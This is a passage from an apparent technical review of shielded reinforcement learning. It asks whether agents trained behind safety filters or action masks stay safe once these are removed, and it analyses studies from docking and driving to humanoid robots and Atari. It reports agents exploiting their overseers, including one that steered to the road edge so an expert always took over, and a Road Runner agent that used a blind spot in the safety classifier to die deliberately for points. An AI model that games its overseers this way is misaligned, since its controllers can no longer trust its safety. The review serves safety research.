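The same implicit simplex filter produced dependent agents in 2D and independent ones in 3D, and the size of the penalty does not explain the difference. The average rewards indicate that the filter held unpenalised agents to the speed limit in 2D but not in 3D, which may be the reason. A spacecraft that never speeds cannot score below about −3, even if it leaves the permitted area and triggers the filter at every step. With the filter on, the unpenalised agents averaged +2 in 2D and −33 in 3D.

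According to the paper's list of rewards, the penalty settings also subtracted at least 0.1 for each step over the limit, a hundred times the penalty for an intervention. If this larger penalty applied to filtered agents during training, those with the 3D filter could learn from the violations it let through. The 2D filter would have kept its agents from incurring the larger penalty, so they would have learned much less. This explanation fits the 2D barrier filters less well, because they also let unpenalised agents speed, yet penalised agents still came to rely on them.

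### Early and late intervention

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the explicit simplex filter is the best one to train with because it intervenes only at the last moment. The agent therefore explores more by its own choices and collects more varied data, which helps it estimate how good each state is. A barrier filter starts correcting earlier and guides the agent away from the edge of the safe set, so the agent collects many nearly identical experiences. An agent that has rarely steered itself near that edge would plausibly do worse there once the filter is removed.

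Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because the implicit simplex filter also intervenes only at the last moment, yet its unpenalised 2D agents fell from 92 to 34 per cent success. The explicit simplex filter also enforced the speed limit poorly. Its unpenalised 2D agents averaged −22.5 with the filter on, far below the −3 that a spacecraft obeying the limit could score. Its advantage may therefore come partly from the violations it allowed. An experiment to isolate the effect of timing would have to compare an early and a late filter that are equally strict.

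### Differences between training runs

According to Hamilton and colleagues, whether an agent becomes dependent is partly due to the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and the random choices made during training. They point to the wide spread of results in the groups that became dependent, such as a success rate of 34 per cent with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points.

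The standard deviation of the success rates does not measure differences between agents, because any set of yes-or-no outcomes that averages 34 per cent has a standard deviation of 47 points. It would be the same whether every agent docked in a third of its tests or a third of the agents always docked and the rest never did.

Better evidence comes from the agents that trained without a filter but were penalised for speeding. The paper reports four groups of ten such agents in 2D docking, one alongside each filter, and all four groups appear to have been trained identically. The groups had 1,000 tests each without a filter, and docked in 68, 69, 76 and 93 per cent of them. Chance in the tests alone would produce differences of only a few points, so individual agents must have differed a great deal.

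A comparison of two filters with ten agents each can easily be wrong by 10 or 20 percentage points. The fall from 92 to 34 per cent is more reliable because it compares the same agents with and without their filter.

The agents trained without a filter also broke the speed limit only about once per episode, as rarely as the best agents trained with one. Hamilton and colleagues therefore rank training with a penalty and no filter first, but recommend using both a filter and a penalty when the agent must also be safe during training.

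### Corrected actions and the choice of algorithm

PPO agents performed badly when training recorded the filter's corrected action instead of the agent's own. In the pendulum task, they still needed 28 interventions per episode, and without the filter they lasted only 65 of the 200 steps on average. In docking, they almost never succeeded, with or without the filter. SAC agents trained on corrected actions balanced the pendulum equally well with and without the filter. This fits the expectation that corrected actions suit off-policy algorithms such as SAC better than on-policy ones such as PPO.

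Krasowski and colleagues also found that recording the safe action helped when the shield moved a proposal to the nearest safe action, but hurt when it substituted a different action. A substitute is less likely to be something the policy would have chosen, which breaks the assumption in on-policy training that the recorded actions come from the policy. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking tasks, though, PPO failed with both kinds of correction.

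Hamilton and colleagues also report that dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC. In docking, however, SAC agents seldom succeeded in any setting, so their success rates could not fall much. Their rewards did fall, and for unpenalised SAC agents trained with the 2D implicit simplex filter, the average dropped from 0.5 with the filter to −49 without it.

### A game with competing snakes

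*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tests whether an agent can do without its shield if it learns which actions the shield blocked. In the experiments, two snakes move through a maze of corridors. A snake wins by being the first to eat all the apples of its own colour or by making its opponent crash into it. At each crossing, the shield computes each corridor's risk of a collision over the next few moves. A strict version blocks any corridor with a risk above 1 per cent, and a permissive version blocks only those above 50 per cent.

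Some agents also received −100 for every action the shield blocked, as much as for losing a game, even if they had not tried to take it. The researchers call a shield that gives this feedback informed. After 270,000 training steps, they tested each agent in 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without any shield. These are the results for the agent that earned a reward for cutting off its opponent:

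| Training | Wins with shield | Wins without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Strict shield, no feedback | 906 | 698 |
| Strict shield, feedback on blocked actions | 919 | 776 |
| Permissive shield, feedback on blocked actions | 925 | 741 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well. With it off, the agent trained behind a strict shield without feedback won 172 fewer games than the agent trained without a shield. Telling the agent which actions were blocked closed a little under half of this gap with the strict shield and a quarter with the permissive one. The feedback therefore helped, but it did not make up for the missing experience.

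The researchers suspect that the penalty came too early. It was also crude, because the strict shield penalised a corridor with a 2 per cent risk of collision as heavily as one where a collision was certain. An agent without a shield would lose, on average, about 2 points to collisions in the first corridor and 100 in the second, so it could learn which risks were worth taking. The permissive shield penalised only serious risks, but it therefore gave the agent fewer warnings.

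The researchers also trained a more cautious agent on a different map, rewarding it for apples but not for cutting off its opponent. Again, the version trained without a shield had the fewest collisions when tested with the shield off. Feedback from the strict shield clearly reduced collisions, but the version given feedback from the permissive shield did no better than the one given no feedback.

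The paper gives only one result for each way of training, so some of the differences may be due to luck. But the agents trained without a shield did better in both settings and in tests repeated every 10,000 training steps, so luck is unlikely to explain the main result.

### Removing an action mask

An action mask, which works like a pre-shield, gives the agent no feedback about what it blocks. Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask in a strategy game and then tested them without it. The agent earned a point when a worker collected a resource and another when the worker delivered it to the base. At each step the agent had to pick a map cell containing one of its own units, and the mask blocked all the other cells. Usually only two cells contained its units, so without the mask a random choice was right 12.5 per cent of the time on the smallest map and 0.35 per cent on the largest.

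With the mask, agents scored 40 points on every map. Without it, their average scores, over four random seeds, fell further on the larger maps:

| Map | Score with mask | Score without mask | Choices of an empty cell per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

A game lasts at most 200 steps, so on the two largest maps the agents wasted most of their turns. This fits the softmax example, since a larger map has hundreds of blocked cells, and even if each keeps only a small probability, their total can exceed that of the two correct cells. The agents still chose correctly far more often than chance, so they had learned something useful. An invalid choice did no damage, and they could try again on the next step.

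Huang and Ontañón compared these agents with others that had trained without a mask and were penalised for invalid choices. On the three larger maps, the penalised agents scored at most 1 point, whatever the size of the penalty. They had learned to avoid invalid choices but had hardly ever found a resource. On the smallest map, agents trained with the best penalty scored 40, better than the agents whose mask had been removed.

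Agents did much worse in a newer test by Zabounidis and colleagues. In Craftax, agents with three different networks scored between 30.4 and 45.6 with their mask and −0.9 without it. Each lost health point lowers the score by 0.1, so an agent that lost nine health points and achieved nothing would score −0.9. In the simpler Craftax-Classic, where the mask also stops the agent from walking into lava and ending the episode, removing the mask lowered the scores from about 19 or 20 to between −0.8 and −0.9.

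The results table labels this test "predicted masks", meaning a learned predictor replaced the true mask. Agents trained only with the true mask had never learned to predict which actions were valid, so part of the collapse may come from a bad mask blocking useful actions rather than from having no mask. This could help explain why Huang and Ontañón's agents kept much more of their skill.

### The tests side by side

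The table below covers the tests above and the SAILR experiments with the half-cheetah robot. It gives the implicit simplex results for docking and the strongest network's results for Craftax.

| Task | What the shield prevented | Feedback about interventions | With shield | Without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Falling | None, or a penalty of 1 | 100% success | 100% success |
| 2D docking | Speeding | None | 92% success | 34% success |
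| 2D docking | Speeding | Penalty of 0.001 | 73% success | 46% success |
| 3D docking | Speeding | None | 50% success | 44% success |
| 3D docking | Speeding | Penalty of 0.001 | 89% success | 92% success |
| Snake, strict shield | Collisions | None | 906 wins | 698 wins |
| Snake, strict shield | Collisions | −100 for each blocked action | 919 wins | 776 wins |
| Strategy game, largest map | Wasted turns | None | 40 points | 17.4 points |
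| Craftax | Useless or fatal moves | None | 45.6 points | −0.9 points (predicted mask) |
| Half-cheetah, 16-step lookahead | Leaving a height range | Penalty and end of episode | Not compared | Consistently safe |
| Half-cheetah, one-step rule | Leaving a height range | Penalty and end of episode | No accidents in training | Consistently unsafe |

Two of these studies isolated the effect of feedback by changing it while keeping the task and the shield the same. In 3D docking, agents sped constantly when trained without a penalty but rarely when trained with one. In the snake game, a penalty made up only part of the difference, and in 2D docking the result depended on the filter. Feedback therefore seems to help, but none of these studies varied the size of the penalty for a given shield. The snake penalty was already as large as the reward for winning, so a larger penalty alone would probably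 not be enough.

How much an agent gains by breaking the rule may matter just as much. The pendulum agents had nothing to gain by leaning over, while the docking agents could save time by speeding and the reckless snake had to take risks to cut off its opponent. This would explain why removing the shield did no harm in the pendulum task. But the pendulum is also a much easier problem, and the two snakes played on different maps, so no study has isolated this factor.

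The consequences of a mistake also differ. An agent in the strategy game can recover from an invalid choice on the next turn, but a snake that collides has lost or tied the game. Two agents that make forbidden choices equally often could therefore get very different scores when tested without the shield.

None of these agents kept learning after the shield was switched off. Carr and colleagues' agents did, and they ended up with very few violations when the shield was faded out gradually. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would take the docking or snake agents that failed without their shield, train half of them further while fading the shield out, and count the violations during that training.

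### What later training methods changed

The docking and snake experiments used a fixed penalty for each intervention. Markgraf and colleagues cite later simulations in which penalties that grew with the size of the correction often worked better than fixed penalties or none, and experiments with real quadrotors that confirmed this. Such penalties reduce action aliasing, but their effect on an agent whose shield is then removed still has to be tested.

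Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents in Craftax to predict which actions were valid. When these agents used their predictions in place of the mask, they scored 43.2, almost as much as the 43.9 scored by agents that had never had a mask. With a simpler training method that treated errors on all actions as equally important, the score was only 21.2.

Another approach trains the policy to imitate the filter's corrections. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) compares agents trained with and without this step. Without it, agents trained with SAC collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes once their filter was off, while those trained with IQL collided in 8.0 per cent. Shield dependence can therefore be severe without this step, but its severity varies greatly with the algorithm.

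## Training methods designed for running without the shield

A designer who plans to remove the shield can prepare the agent during training. The simplest method is an intervention penalty that grows with the size of the shield's correction. Markgraf and colleagues used this penalty to counter action aliasing. Newer methods add a reward based on a barrier function or train the policy to copy the shield's corrections.

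### Penalising large corrections

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. The flight had 250 control steps, each earning up to 1 point depending on how close the drone was to the path. The drone had to stay inside a box 5 per cent smaller than the figure-eight, so following the path exactly would have broken this rule. At every step, the filter planned 20 steps ahead and made the smallest change to the rotors' thrusts that kept a safe plan available.

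The agents learned with PPO, and each correction by the filter reduced their reward by a weight times the correction's squared size. Every episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. The researchers trained five agents for each weight and tested them from 100 starting points, with the filter on and off. The table gives the average score, excluding the penalties.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
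|---|---|---|
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |

The docking and snake experiments left open how much the size of the penalty matters. In the drone experiment, it determined whether the drone could fly at all without its filter. A penalty weight of 1 gave the best results with the filter on but left the drone almost useless with it off. A designer who tunes the penalty while the filter is running would therefore pick a value that leaves the agent dependent on it.

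Although the average score stayed the same, removing the filter raised its standard deviation from 14 to 50 even at a weight of 10, so some flights must have gone badly wrong.

The scores also don't measure safety. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, agents from every training method broke constraints when tested with the filter off, though none did with it on. Larger penalties reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The researchers advise keeping the filter even when training includes a penalty. They aimed for the best performance with the filter on and tested without it as a side experiment.

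In theory the penalty should do better because, by the same argument as for SAILR, the best policy never triggers the filter and so would fly the same way without it. But training only approximates the best policy, and a squared penalty does little to discourage the small corrections that remain.

### Driving beside an expert

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaces the fixed penalty with one that adjusts automatically. Its method, EGPO, trains an agent to drive in a simulator under a guardian, which consists of a previously trained expert policy and a switch. The switch gives the expert control if the expert would be very unlikely to choose the agent's proposed action.

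This guardian acts as a shield but has no safety proof. When the expert drove alone, it reached its destination in 86 per cent of test episodes and collided with vehicles, cones or warning triangles an average of 1.26 times per episode.

An agent that trains with an expert ready to take over can earn a high reward by driving badly, because the expert then drives well. Peng and colleagues therefore limit how often the expert may intervene in an episode. The weight of the intervention penalty rises while interventions exceed the limit and falls once the agent needs less help. The update also accounts for how long the excess has lasted and how fast it is changing, which keeps the weight from oscillating.

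In states where the expert took control, they also train the critic to lower its value estimates for the agent's proposed actions and raise them for the expert's actions. The critic can then distinguish bad proposals from good ones, even though the outcomes of the bad ones are never observed.

Peng and colleagues ran all their final tests without the guardian, on 50 road layouts that the agents had not seen in training. They trained each version of the method five times.

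| Driver | Success rate | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| EGPO without the intervention limit | 0% | 1.00 |
| EGPO without any task reward | 79% | 0.43 |
| EGPO with a switch based on distances | 57% | 0.91 |
| SAC without a guardian, penalised for collisions | 68% | 8.68 |

Without an intervention limit, the agent became entirely dependent on the shield. It learned to steer straight for the edge of the road, which made the expert take over every time in training, and it failed every test. With the limit, the agent drove about as successfully as its teacher and had fewer than half as many collisions. It still averaged more than one collision every two episodes, so it drove competently without the guardian but was far from safe.

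The agent that received no task reward did surprisingly well, given that its only guide was when and how the expert took over. Interventions evidently carry a good deal of information about the task as well as about danger, but less when the guardian is too strict. Raising the switch's threshold beyond a fairly low level made the final policy worse because the agent had less freedom to explore. Weaker experts led to more accidents during training and worse driving afterwards.

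In a small trial on a single map, a person replaced the expert and intervened by pressing a paddle on the steering wheel. The agent reached a success rate of 90 per cent after 15,000 steps, whereas a version of SAC with a limit on collisions took 185,000 steps to do about as well. Peng and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the risk during training, which depends on how often the expert errs, but the bound does not cover driving without the guardian.

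### Adding the barrier to the reward

*CBF-RL*, by Yang, Werner, de Sa and Ames, combines a filter with a reward derived from the same barrier function. In the simplest case, the agent directly chooses a robot's velocity $v$, and $h$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The barrier condition is $\nabla h\cdot v\ge -kh$, where $k$ is a positive constant. If the agent's chosen velocity violates this condition, the filter removes just enough of the motion towards the obstacle to satisfy it and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. With only one constraint, a short formula gives the corrected velocity, which keeps the filter fast when thousands of simulated robots train at once.

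At each step the agent also receives the reward

$$\min\{\nabla h\cdot v+kh,\;0\}\;+\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v-v^{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)-1,$$

where $v$ is the proposed velocity, $v^{\text{safe}}$ is the filtered one and $\sigma$ sets the scale. Both parts are zero when the filter leaves the proposal unchanged.

Suppose a robot is half a metre from an obstacle and $k$ is 2, so it may approach at up to 1 metre a second. If it proposes 1.6, the filter reduces this to 1. The first part of the reward is −0.6 and the second, with $\sigma=0.5$, is about −0.76. In the navigation task, the researchers multiplied the sum by 100, so the robot would lose 136 points for this one proposal, while a step straight towards the goal earns about 20. It would still lose about 1 point for an excess of only 0.01 metres a second. The first part shrinks in proportion to the excess, so small corrections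 are still noticeably penalised, which is an advantage over a squared penalty.

The researchers trained agents with both components, with each one alone and with neither. They counted how often each agent reached its goal in 1,000 random arrangements of obstacles.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
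| Barrier reward only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

Agents trained with the filter alone and then run without it reached the goal less often than agents that had no safety training at all, as one would expect from action aliasing.

The barrier reward accounted for nearly all of the agents' success without the filter. Adding the filter during training raised that success rate from 91.9 to 92.7 per cent, a difference that could easily arise by chance in 1,000 tests. The filter had clearer benefits during training, when it prevented violations and sped up learning. It may also have made the policy more robust. When random disturbances of about 20 per cent of top speed affected the robot's motion, agents trained with both components succeeded in 91.7 per cent of tests without the filter, compared with 87.6 per cent for agents trained with the reward alone. The paper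 gives one figure for each method, so it is unknown how much the results vary between training runs.

Removing the filter still raised the failure rate of the best agents from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent, which would be unacceptable for a robot that works near people.

### Humanoid robots without an online filter

The researchers then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and ran it in the real world without a filter. In the first task, an operator's commands would have made it walk into obstacles, which it detected with a depth camera and avoided by changing its velocity. In the second task, it climbed stairs without vision, using only measurements of its own joints and balance. The barrier for this task measured the distance between the swinging foot and the front of the next step, which was available in the simulator but not to the robot.

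The robot climbed stairs made of wooden pallets, two kinds of outdoor concrete stairs, and steps 30 centimetres high. On the high steps, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when it used a policy trained without the filter or the barrier reward. These runs show that the method can work on real hardware, but *CBF-RL* does not report the number of attempts or the failure rate. The robot tests compared the full method only with ordinary training, so they do not show which component helped.

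Two later projects used the same approach. In one of them, *HULK*, Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to walk with heavy loads, using a barrier that represents balance. In simulation, the barrier reduced their overall measure of imbalance by 35.7 per cent, and the finished robot runs on its network alone.

*PAC-MAN* (Yang, Li and Ames, 2026) found a limit to what a policy can learn from a barrier. In its experiments, a humanoid has about 0.6 seconds to dodge a ball thrown from two or three metres away. The paper compares a light barrier reward, which penalises letting the ball close in too fast on any part of the body, with a stronger version that also computes a correction for the joints and penalises its size. When the robot was given the ball's exact position, the policy trained with the stronger reward did best, with its filter running. With only a fixed head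 camera and no filter, that policy did worse than the one trained with the light reward. Its performance recovered when a movable camera kept the ball in view, or when a filter with exact data on the ball ran during the test.

A policy can reproduce a correction only if its own sensors detect the situation that requires it. Yang and colleagues therefore put the light version on the real robot. Without a filter, the robot avoided the ball and stayed upright in 95 per cent of throws. In simulated training, balls hit the robot, and each hit ended the episode, so this agent also learned from accidents.

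### Distilling the filter of a robot team

A safety filter for a team of robots becomes harder to run as the team grows, because it has to prevent every pair from colliding. The number of pairs rises from 3 for three robots to 190 for twenty. The filter must also collect every robot's position and proposed command before any of them can move. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, by Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, uses such a filter in training and then lets each robot act without the filter, using what it senses nearby. The robots are discs that cross a square arena with round obstacles.

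The first half of the method changes what the critic learns. Most actor-critic algorithms train the critic to estimate the value of actions the current policy proposes, but behind a filter, action aliasing makes those estimates unreliable. Gadipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by using implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates values only for actions the robots have executed.

IQL estimates how good a state is from the executed actions, giving more weight to the ones that turned out well. It then trains the policy to imitate the executed actions, and the better an action did compared with the estimate, the more it counts. Actions executed when the filter intervened count up to six times as much. The filter approved every action the policy learns to imitate, so training doesn't push the policy towards unsafe ones.

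Passing each of the policy's next actions through the filter first would also give the critic correct targets. For this team, the filter would have to solve 8,192 optimisation problems per training step, which would take about three seconds.

However, IQL cannot reliably teach the policy how to act in near-collisions, because the filter keeps the robots away from danger and the training data contain almost none. Once the filter is removed, small errors can take the robots into these situations.

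Filter distillation trains the policy on a batch of 256 states at each update. About 40 per cent are invented states that place robots within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or each other, and heading towards it. The rest are recorded states, half of them with random changes to the positions and speeds. For each state, a simple hand-written controller proposes a command that steers towards the goal and around obstacles. The filter corrects this command, and the policy learns to output the corrected version, called the label. No robot has to move during this process, so the policy can be trained on thousands of near-collisions without any taking place.

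### From the training loss to the safety margin

The distillation loss $L$ is the average squared difference between the policy's commands and the labels, measured as a fraction of the maximum command. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that a small loss limits how far a robot can intrude into its safety margin. The proof is simplest for robots that can change their velocity instantly.

The first step converts the loss $L$ into a label error $e$, the distance between the whole team's commands and the labels. For $n$ robots with a maximum command of $u_{\max}$, the average of $e^2$ is at most $n\,u_{\max}^2L$.

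The second step converts the label error into a constraint violation. The filter requires $a\cdot u\ge b$ for each obstacle, wall and pair of robots, where $a=\nabla h$ and $b=-kh$. Let $\pi$ be the policy's command and $y$ the label. The violation $\nu$, which the paper calls the residual, is the amount by which $a\cdot\pi$ falls short of $b$, or zero if it does not. The shortfall can be split into two parts:

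$$b-a\cdot\pi=(b-a\cdot y)+a\cdot(y-\pi).$$

The first part is never positive because the label satisfies the constraint. The second is at most $\lVert a\rVert e$, so $\nu\le\lVert a\rVert e$. The length of $a$ is 1 for obstacles and walls and $\sqrt2$ for pairs of robots.

The last step follows the barrier over time. If a control step lasts $\Delta t$, then

$$h_{t+1}\;\ge\;(1-k\,\Delta t)\,h_t-\Delta t\,\nu_t.$$

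In the experiments, $k=3$ and $\Delta t=0.05$ seconds, so $1-k\,\Delta t$ is 0.85. The effect of one bad command therefore shrinks by 15 per cent with every later step and halves in about a fifth of a second. It shrinks because the constraint requires a robot inside its margin to retreat, and any failure to retreat counts as a new violation. Errors therefore do not accumulate over a long journey. If the violation never exceeds $\bar\nu$, the robot never intrudes by more than $\bar\nu/k$.

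Measurements from a team of five robots show how tight these limits are. The loss was 0.012 and the maximum command was 2 metres a second, so the average squared label error is at most $5\times2^2\times0.012=0.24$, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.49 metres a second. ("Typical" here means the square root of the average square.)

| | Obstacles | Other robots |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | 7.5 cm | 20 cm |
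| Constant violation that would use up the margin | 0.225 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| Typical violation that the loss allows | 0.49 m/s | 0.69 m/s |
| Typical violation measured | At most 0.05 m/s | At most 0.05 m/s |

The loss alone does not guarantee that the constraints hold in this case, because it allows violations larger than the margins can absorb. Counting only the error of the one robot near the obstacle would lower 0.49 to about 0.22, right at the limit. The measured violations are much smaller because most deviations from the labels are harmless. For example, a robot can drive slightly slower than the label or pass an obstacle at a slightly greater distance without breaking a constraint.

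The average violation was 0.05 metres a second. A constant violation of that size would take a robot only 1.7 centimetres into its margin, but some violations were larger, and collisions occurred in 0.7 per cent of this team's episodes without the filter.

### The coverage assumption

The loss is an average over the invented and recorded states, but the robots may spend their time in different states after the filter is removed. The proof bounds the probability of a collision by assuming that there is a constant $C$ such that the deployed robots visit no group of states more than $C$ times as often as distillation samples it. If narrow gaps make up 1 per cent of the distillation states and 5 per cent of the deployed robots' time, $C$ is at least 5. If the robots visit narrow gaps but distillation never samples them, no value of $C$ is large enough, and a small loss gives no information about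 what happens there.

Under this assumption, the probability that a robot has intruded beyond its margin $\rho$ at any given step is at most

$$C\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(k\rho)^2},$$

where the average is over the distillation states. With $C=1$ and a typical violation of 0.05, the limit for an obstacle is $(0.05/0.225)^2$, or about 5 per cent per step. The proof adds up the steps to cover a whole journey, so the limit passes 100 per cent after about one second. The observed rate was 0.7 per cent for entire episodes of up to 50 seconds.

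The paper's claim that the training loss "certifies the safety of the filter-free policy" is therefore too strong for this example. The loss is more useful for comparing policies. Across 21 policies for robots without momentum, the rank correlation between the loss and the collision rate was 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings.

Gadipudi and colleagues measured how large $C$ had to be for the proof to hold. On the scenes used in training, it was at most 0.83 for obstacles and walls, because distillation concentrates on dangerous states, but it reached 8 for pairs of robots. Measuring $C$ requires running the policy without the filter, so a designer without a simulator has to accept the assumption untested.

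The guarantee is even weaker for robots with momentum. Such a robot may be too fast and too close to stop, and then no label satisfies the constraint. The limit for these robots also contains an extra term that can use up most of the margin. In one simulated test, a glancing approach used 8 to 10 centimetres of a 10-centimetre margin. The researchers rely on experiments for these robots.

A robot also cannot know what its neighbour is about to do, whereas the joint filter knows both commands, so no policy with local sensing can match the labels perfectly. The proof handles this by splitting each pair's constraint between the two robots. If each robot violates its part by at most half of the total allowed violation, they do not collide.

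### Which component prevents the collisions

Gadipudi and colleagues tested the components separately on three robots with momentum and local sensing, which had to cross an arena with four obstacles. They trained each version three times and, after each training run, tested it for 100 episodes without the filter.

| Training behind the filter | Episodes with a collision | Robots that reached their goal |
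|---|---|---|
| SAC, a standard actor-critic algorithm | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL, learning only from executed actions | 8.0% | 99.9% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 95.4% |
| IQL with distillation (the full method) | 0% | 93.4% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 93.2% |

The SAC team is the clearest example so far of an agent that completes its task but is unsafe. All its robots reached their goals, but they collided in nearly every episode. Learning only from executed actions removed most of the collisions, and distillation removed the rest.

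With distillation, the choice of learning algorithm made no difference to safety on this task. Distillation alone did almost as well as the full method, so these policies' behaviour comes mostly from the hand-written controller and the filter rather than from reinforcement learning. When the researchers reduced the weight of distillation to a fifth, 97.9 per cent of robots reached their goals, still without collisions in these scenes, but the policy became less safe in larger teams. For tasks such as walking, where a competent controller is hard to write by hand, distillation would need another source of sensible proposals.

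Policies with local sensing were safer than policies with a view of the whole arena. The full-view policies, which used a different type of network, collided in 8.3 per cent of episodes in the same setting because they cut corners in narrow gaps where the local policies waited.

### The comparison with CBF-RL

In the same paper, filter distillation does far better than CBF-RL on robots with momentum and local sensing, again with the filter off.

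| Robots and obstacles | Distillation: collisions / goals reached | CBF-RL: collisions / goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 robot, 4 obstacles | 0% / 100% | 2.7% / 99.0% |
| 3 robots, 2 obstacles | 0% / 100% | 22.7% / 99.3% |
| 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 0% / 93.4% | 44.0% / 11.4% |

The original CBF-RL method trains a single robot with PPO. For this comparison, Gadipudi and colleagues rebuilt it for several robots using SAC, the algorithm that did worst in their own component test. They tried three weights for the barrier reward, with one training run each. The largest worked best, so a still larger weight might have worked better.

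In the hardest setting, the rebuilt version reached at most 13 per cent of its goals even with the filter on. Because it had failed to learn the task, little can be learned from its results there about removing a filter. Gadipudi and colleagues suggest that the barrier reward discourages the agent from approaching anything, which it must do to get through a crowd. But the reward penalises only approaching too fast, so a slower policy should have been able to avoid the penalty.

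The setting with two obstacles is more informative because CBF-RL learned to reach the goals there but still collided in more than a fifth of episodes. The gap is small with a single robot, which is the setting closest to the original method. The comparison supports distillation for teams, but it does not show that CBF-RL works poorly on the problems it was designed for.

### What removing the filter saves

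With twenty robots, the joint filter takes 16.9 milliseconds per control step, about a third of the 50 milliseconds available, not counting the time to collect every robot's data. A robot running the distilled policy takes 0.6 milliseconds regardless of team size and doesn't need to communicate. With three robots, the filter takes only 0.3 milliseconds, less than the policy itself, so computation time is a good reason to remove the filter only in larger teams.

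### How these methods differ from a fade-out

In Carr and colleagues' fade-out, the agent learns about danger by making forbidden moves and experiencing the consequences. With filter distillation, the robots execute only commands corrected by the filter, and they had no recorded collisions during training. CBF-RL also filters every action in training. Filtering during training is a major advantage for a robot that has to learn in the real world.

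However, these methods require more of the shield than a fade-out does. During a fade-out, the shield only has to identify which actions are allowed in the agent's current state. A correction penalty also requires a measure of how far each proposed action was from a safe one. Distillation requires the filter to produce an output for any state the designer makes up, with 256 such states per update and two updates per training step. This is feasible for a filter that consists of formulas, but not for a person using a paddle on the steering wheel.

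Distillation also passes on the shield's excess caution. A distilled policy learns to keep the filter's full margin even where a smaller one would be safe. In the arena with four obstacles, the filter brought only 95 per cent of robots to their goals, and the policies that imitated it most closely did slightly worse. A fade-out instead gives the agent a chance to learn which forbidden actions are harmless.

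None of these studies combined the two approaches, but a designer could distill the shield first and then fade it out in a simulator. The agent would already avoid most of what the shield forbids when the fading began, and the unshielded episodes could correct the excess caution it learned from the shield.

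## Evidence on whether safe behaviour lasts and how much testing it takes

An agent that is safe when its shield is removed can become unsafe later because it keeps learning or meets conditions it did not train in. Few studies have followed agents long enough to see this happen. The most direct experiment, from 2017, used video games.

### A human shield for Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person acted as the shield for agents learning three Atari games. The person watched the slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that was about to cause a forbidden outcome. The agent was not allowed to move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot its own barriers in Space Invaders, or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner.

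Training then continued in one of two ways. Some agents kept a shield, now run by an image classifier trained on the person's decisions. The others had their shield switched off suddenly and trained further without it, as in Carr and colleagues' experiment, but received a penalty for each forbidden action. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so breaking the rule could never benefit the agent.

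Agents that never had oversight caused more than ten thousand forbidden outcomes in each game. The penalised agents caused far fewer but never stopped completely in any of the three games, and their rate seemed to settle at a low level above zero.

To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often Pong agents that still had the classifier attempted a forbidden action. They ran the agents with learning on and with learning frozen. They also compared agents that sampled actions from the policy's probabilities with agents that always took the most probable action. The table gives attempts per episode, with standard errors in brackets.

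| Choice of action | Learning continues | Learning frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Random, following the policy | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

The ordinary learning agent, in the top left cell, made about one attempt in every 83 episodes. Removing the randomness did not help while learning continued, but freezing the agent did. Saunders and colleagues attribute the continued attempts to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier skill while it trains on other data. An agent that has mastered Pong stays away from the bottom of the screen, so its recent experience contains no forbidden moves, and later updates can undo what it learned about them. Eventually it tries one again, receives the penalty and relearns the rule. In one agent that had already mastered the game, the probability of a forbidden action kept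 swinging between one in a billion and three in ten.

The table does not give the number of episodes behind each figure. If the standard errors treat episodes as independent, they imply very roughly 700 and 250 episodes for the two learning agents and 3,000 for the frozen agent with random choices. The number cannot be estimated this way where the standard error is zero. If the zero came from only 250 episodes, the true rate could still be as high as 0.012, the same as for the ordinary learning agent.

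The point at which learning stops also matters, because the probability swings so widely. Freezing the agent fixes the probability at its current value, so doing this at a bad moment would make the fault permanent. Forgetting also does not explain why the learning agent made six times as many attempts when it always took its most probable action. Perhaps such an agent repeats a mistake every time it reaches the same situation, and collects less varied experience to learn from.

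In the Road Runner experiment, an early version of the classifier kept deaths rare for 16 million frames, until the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner for its pursuer, where the classifier did not recognise the danger. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay a part of the first level that earned more points than the second level. The death rate rose almost to that of agents with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the classifier's training data and retrained it, which cut the average death rate to a twentieth but not to zero.

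### Why a trained agent repeats old mistakes

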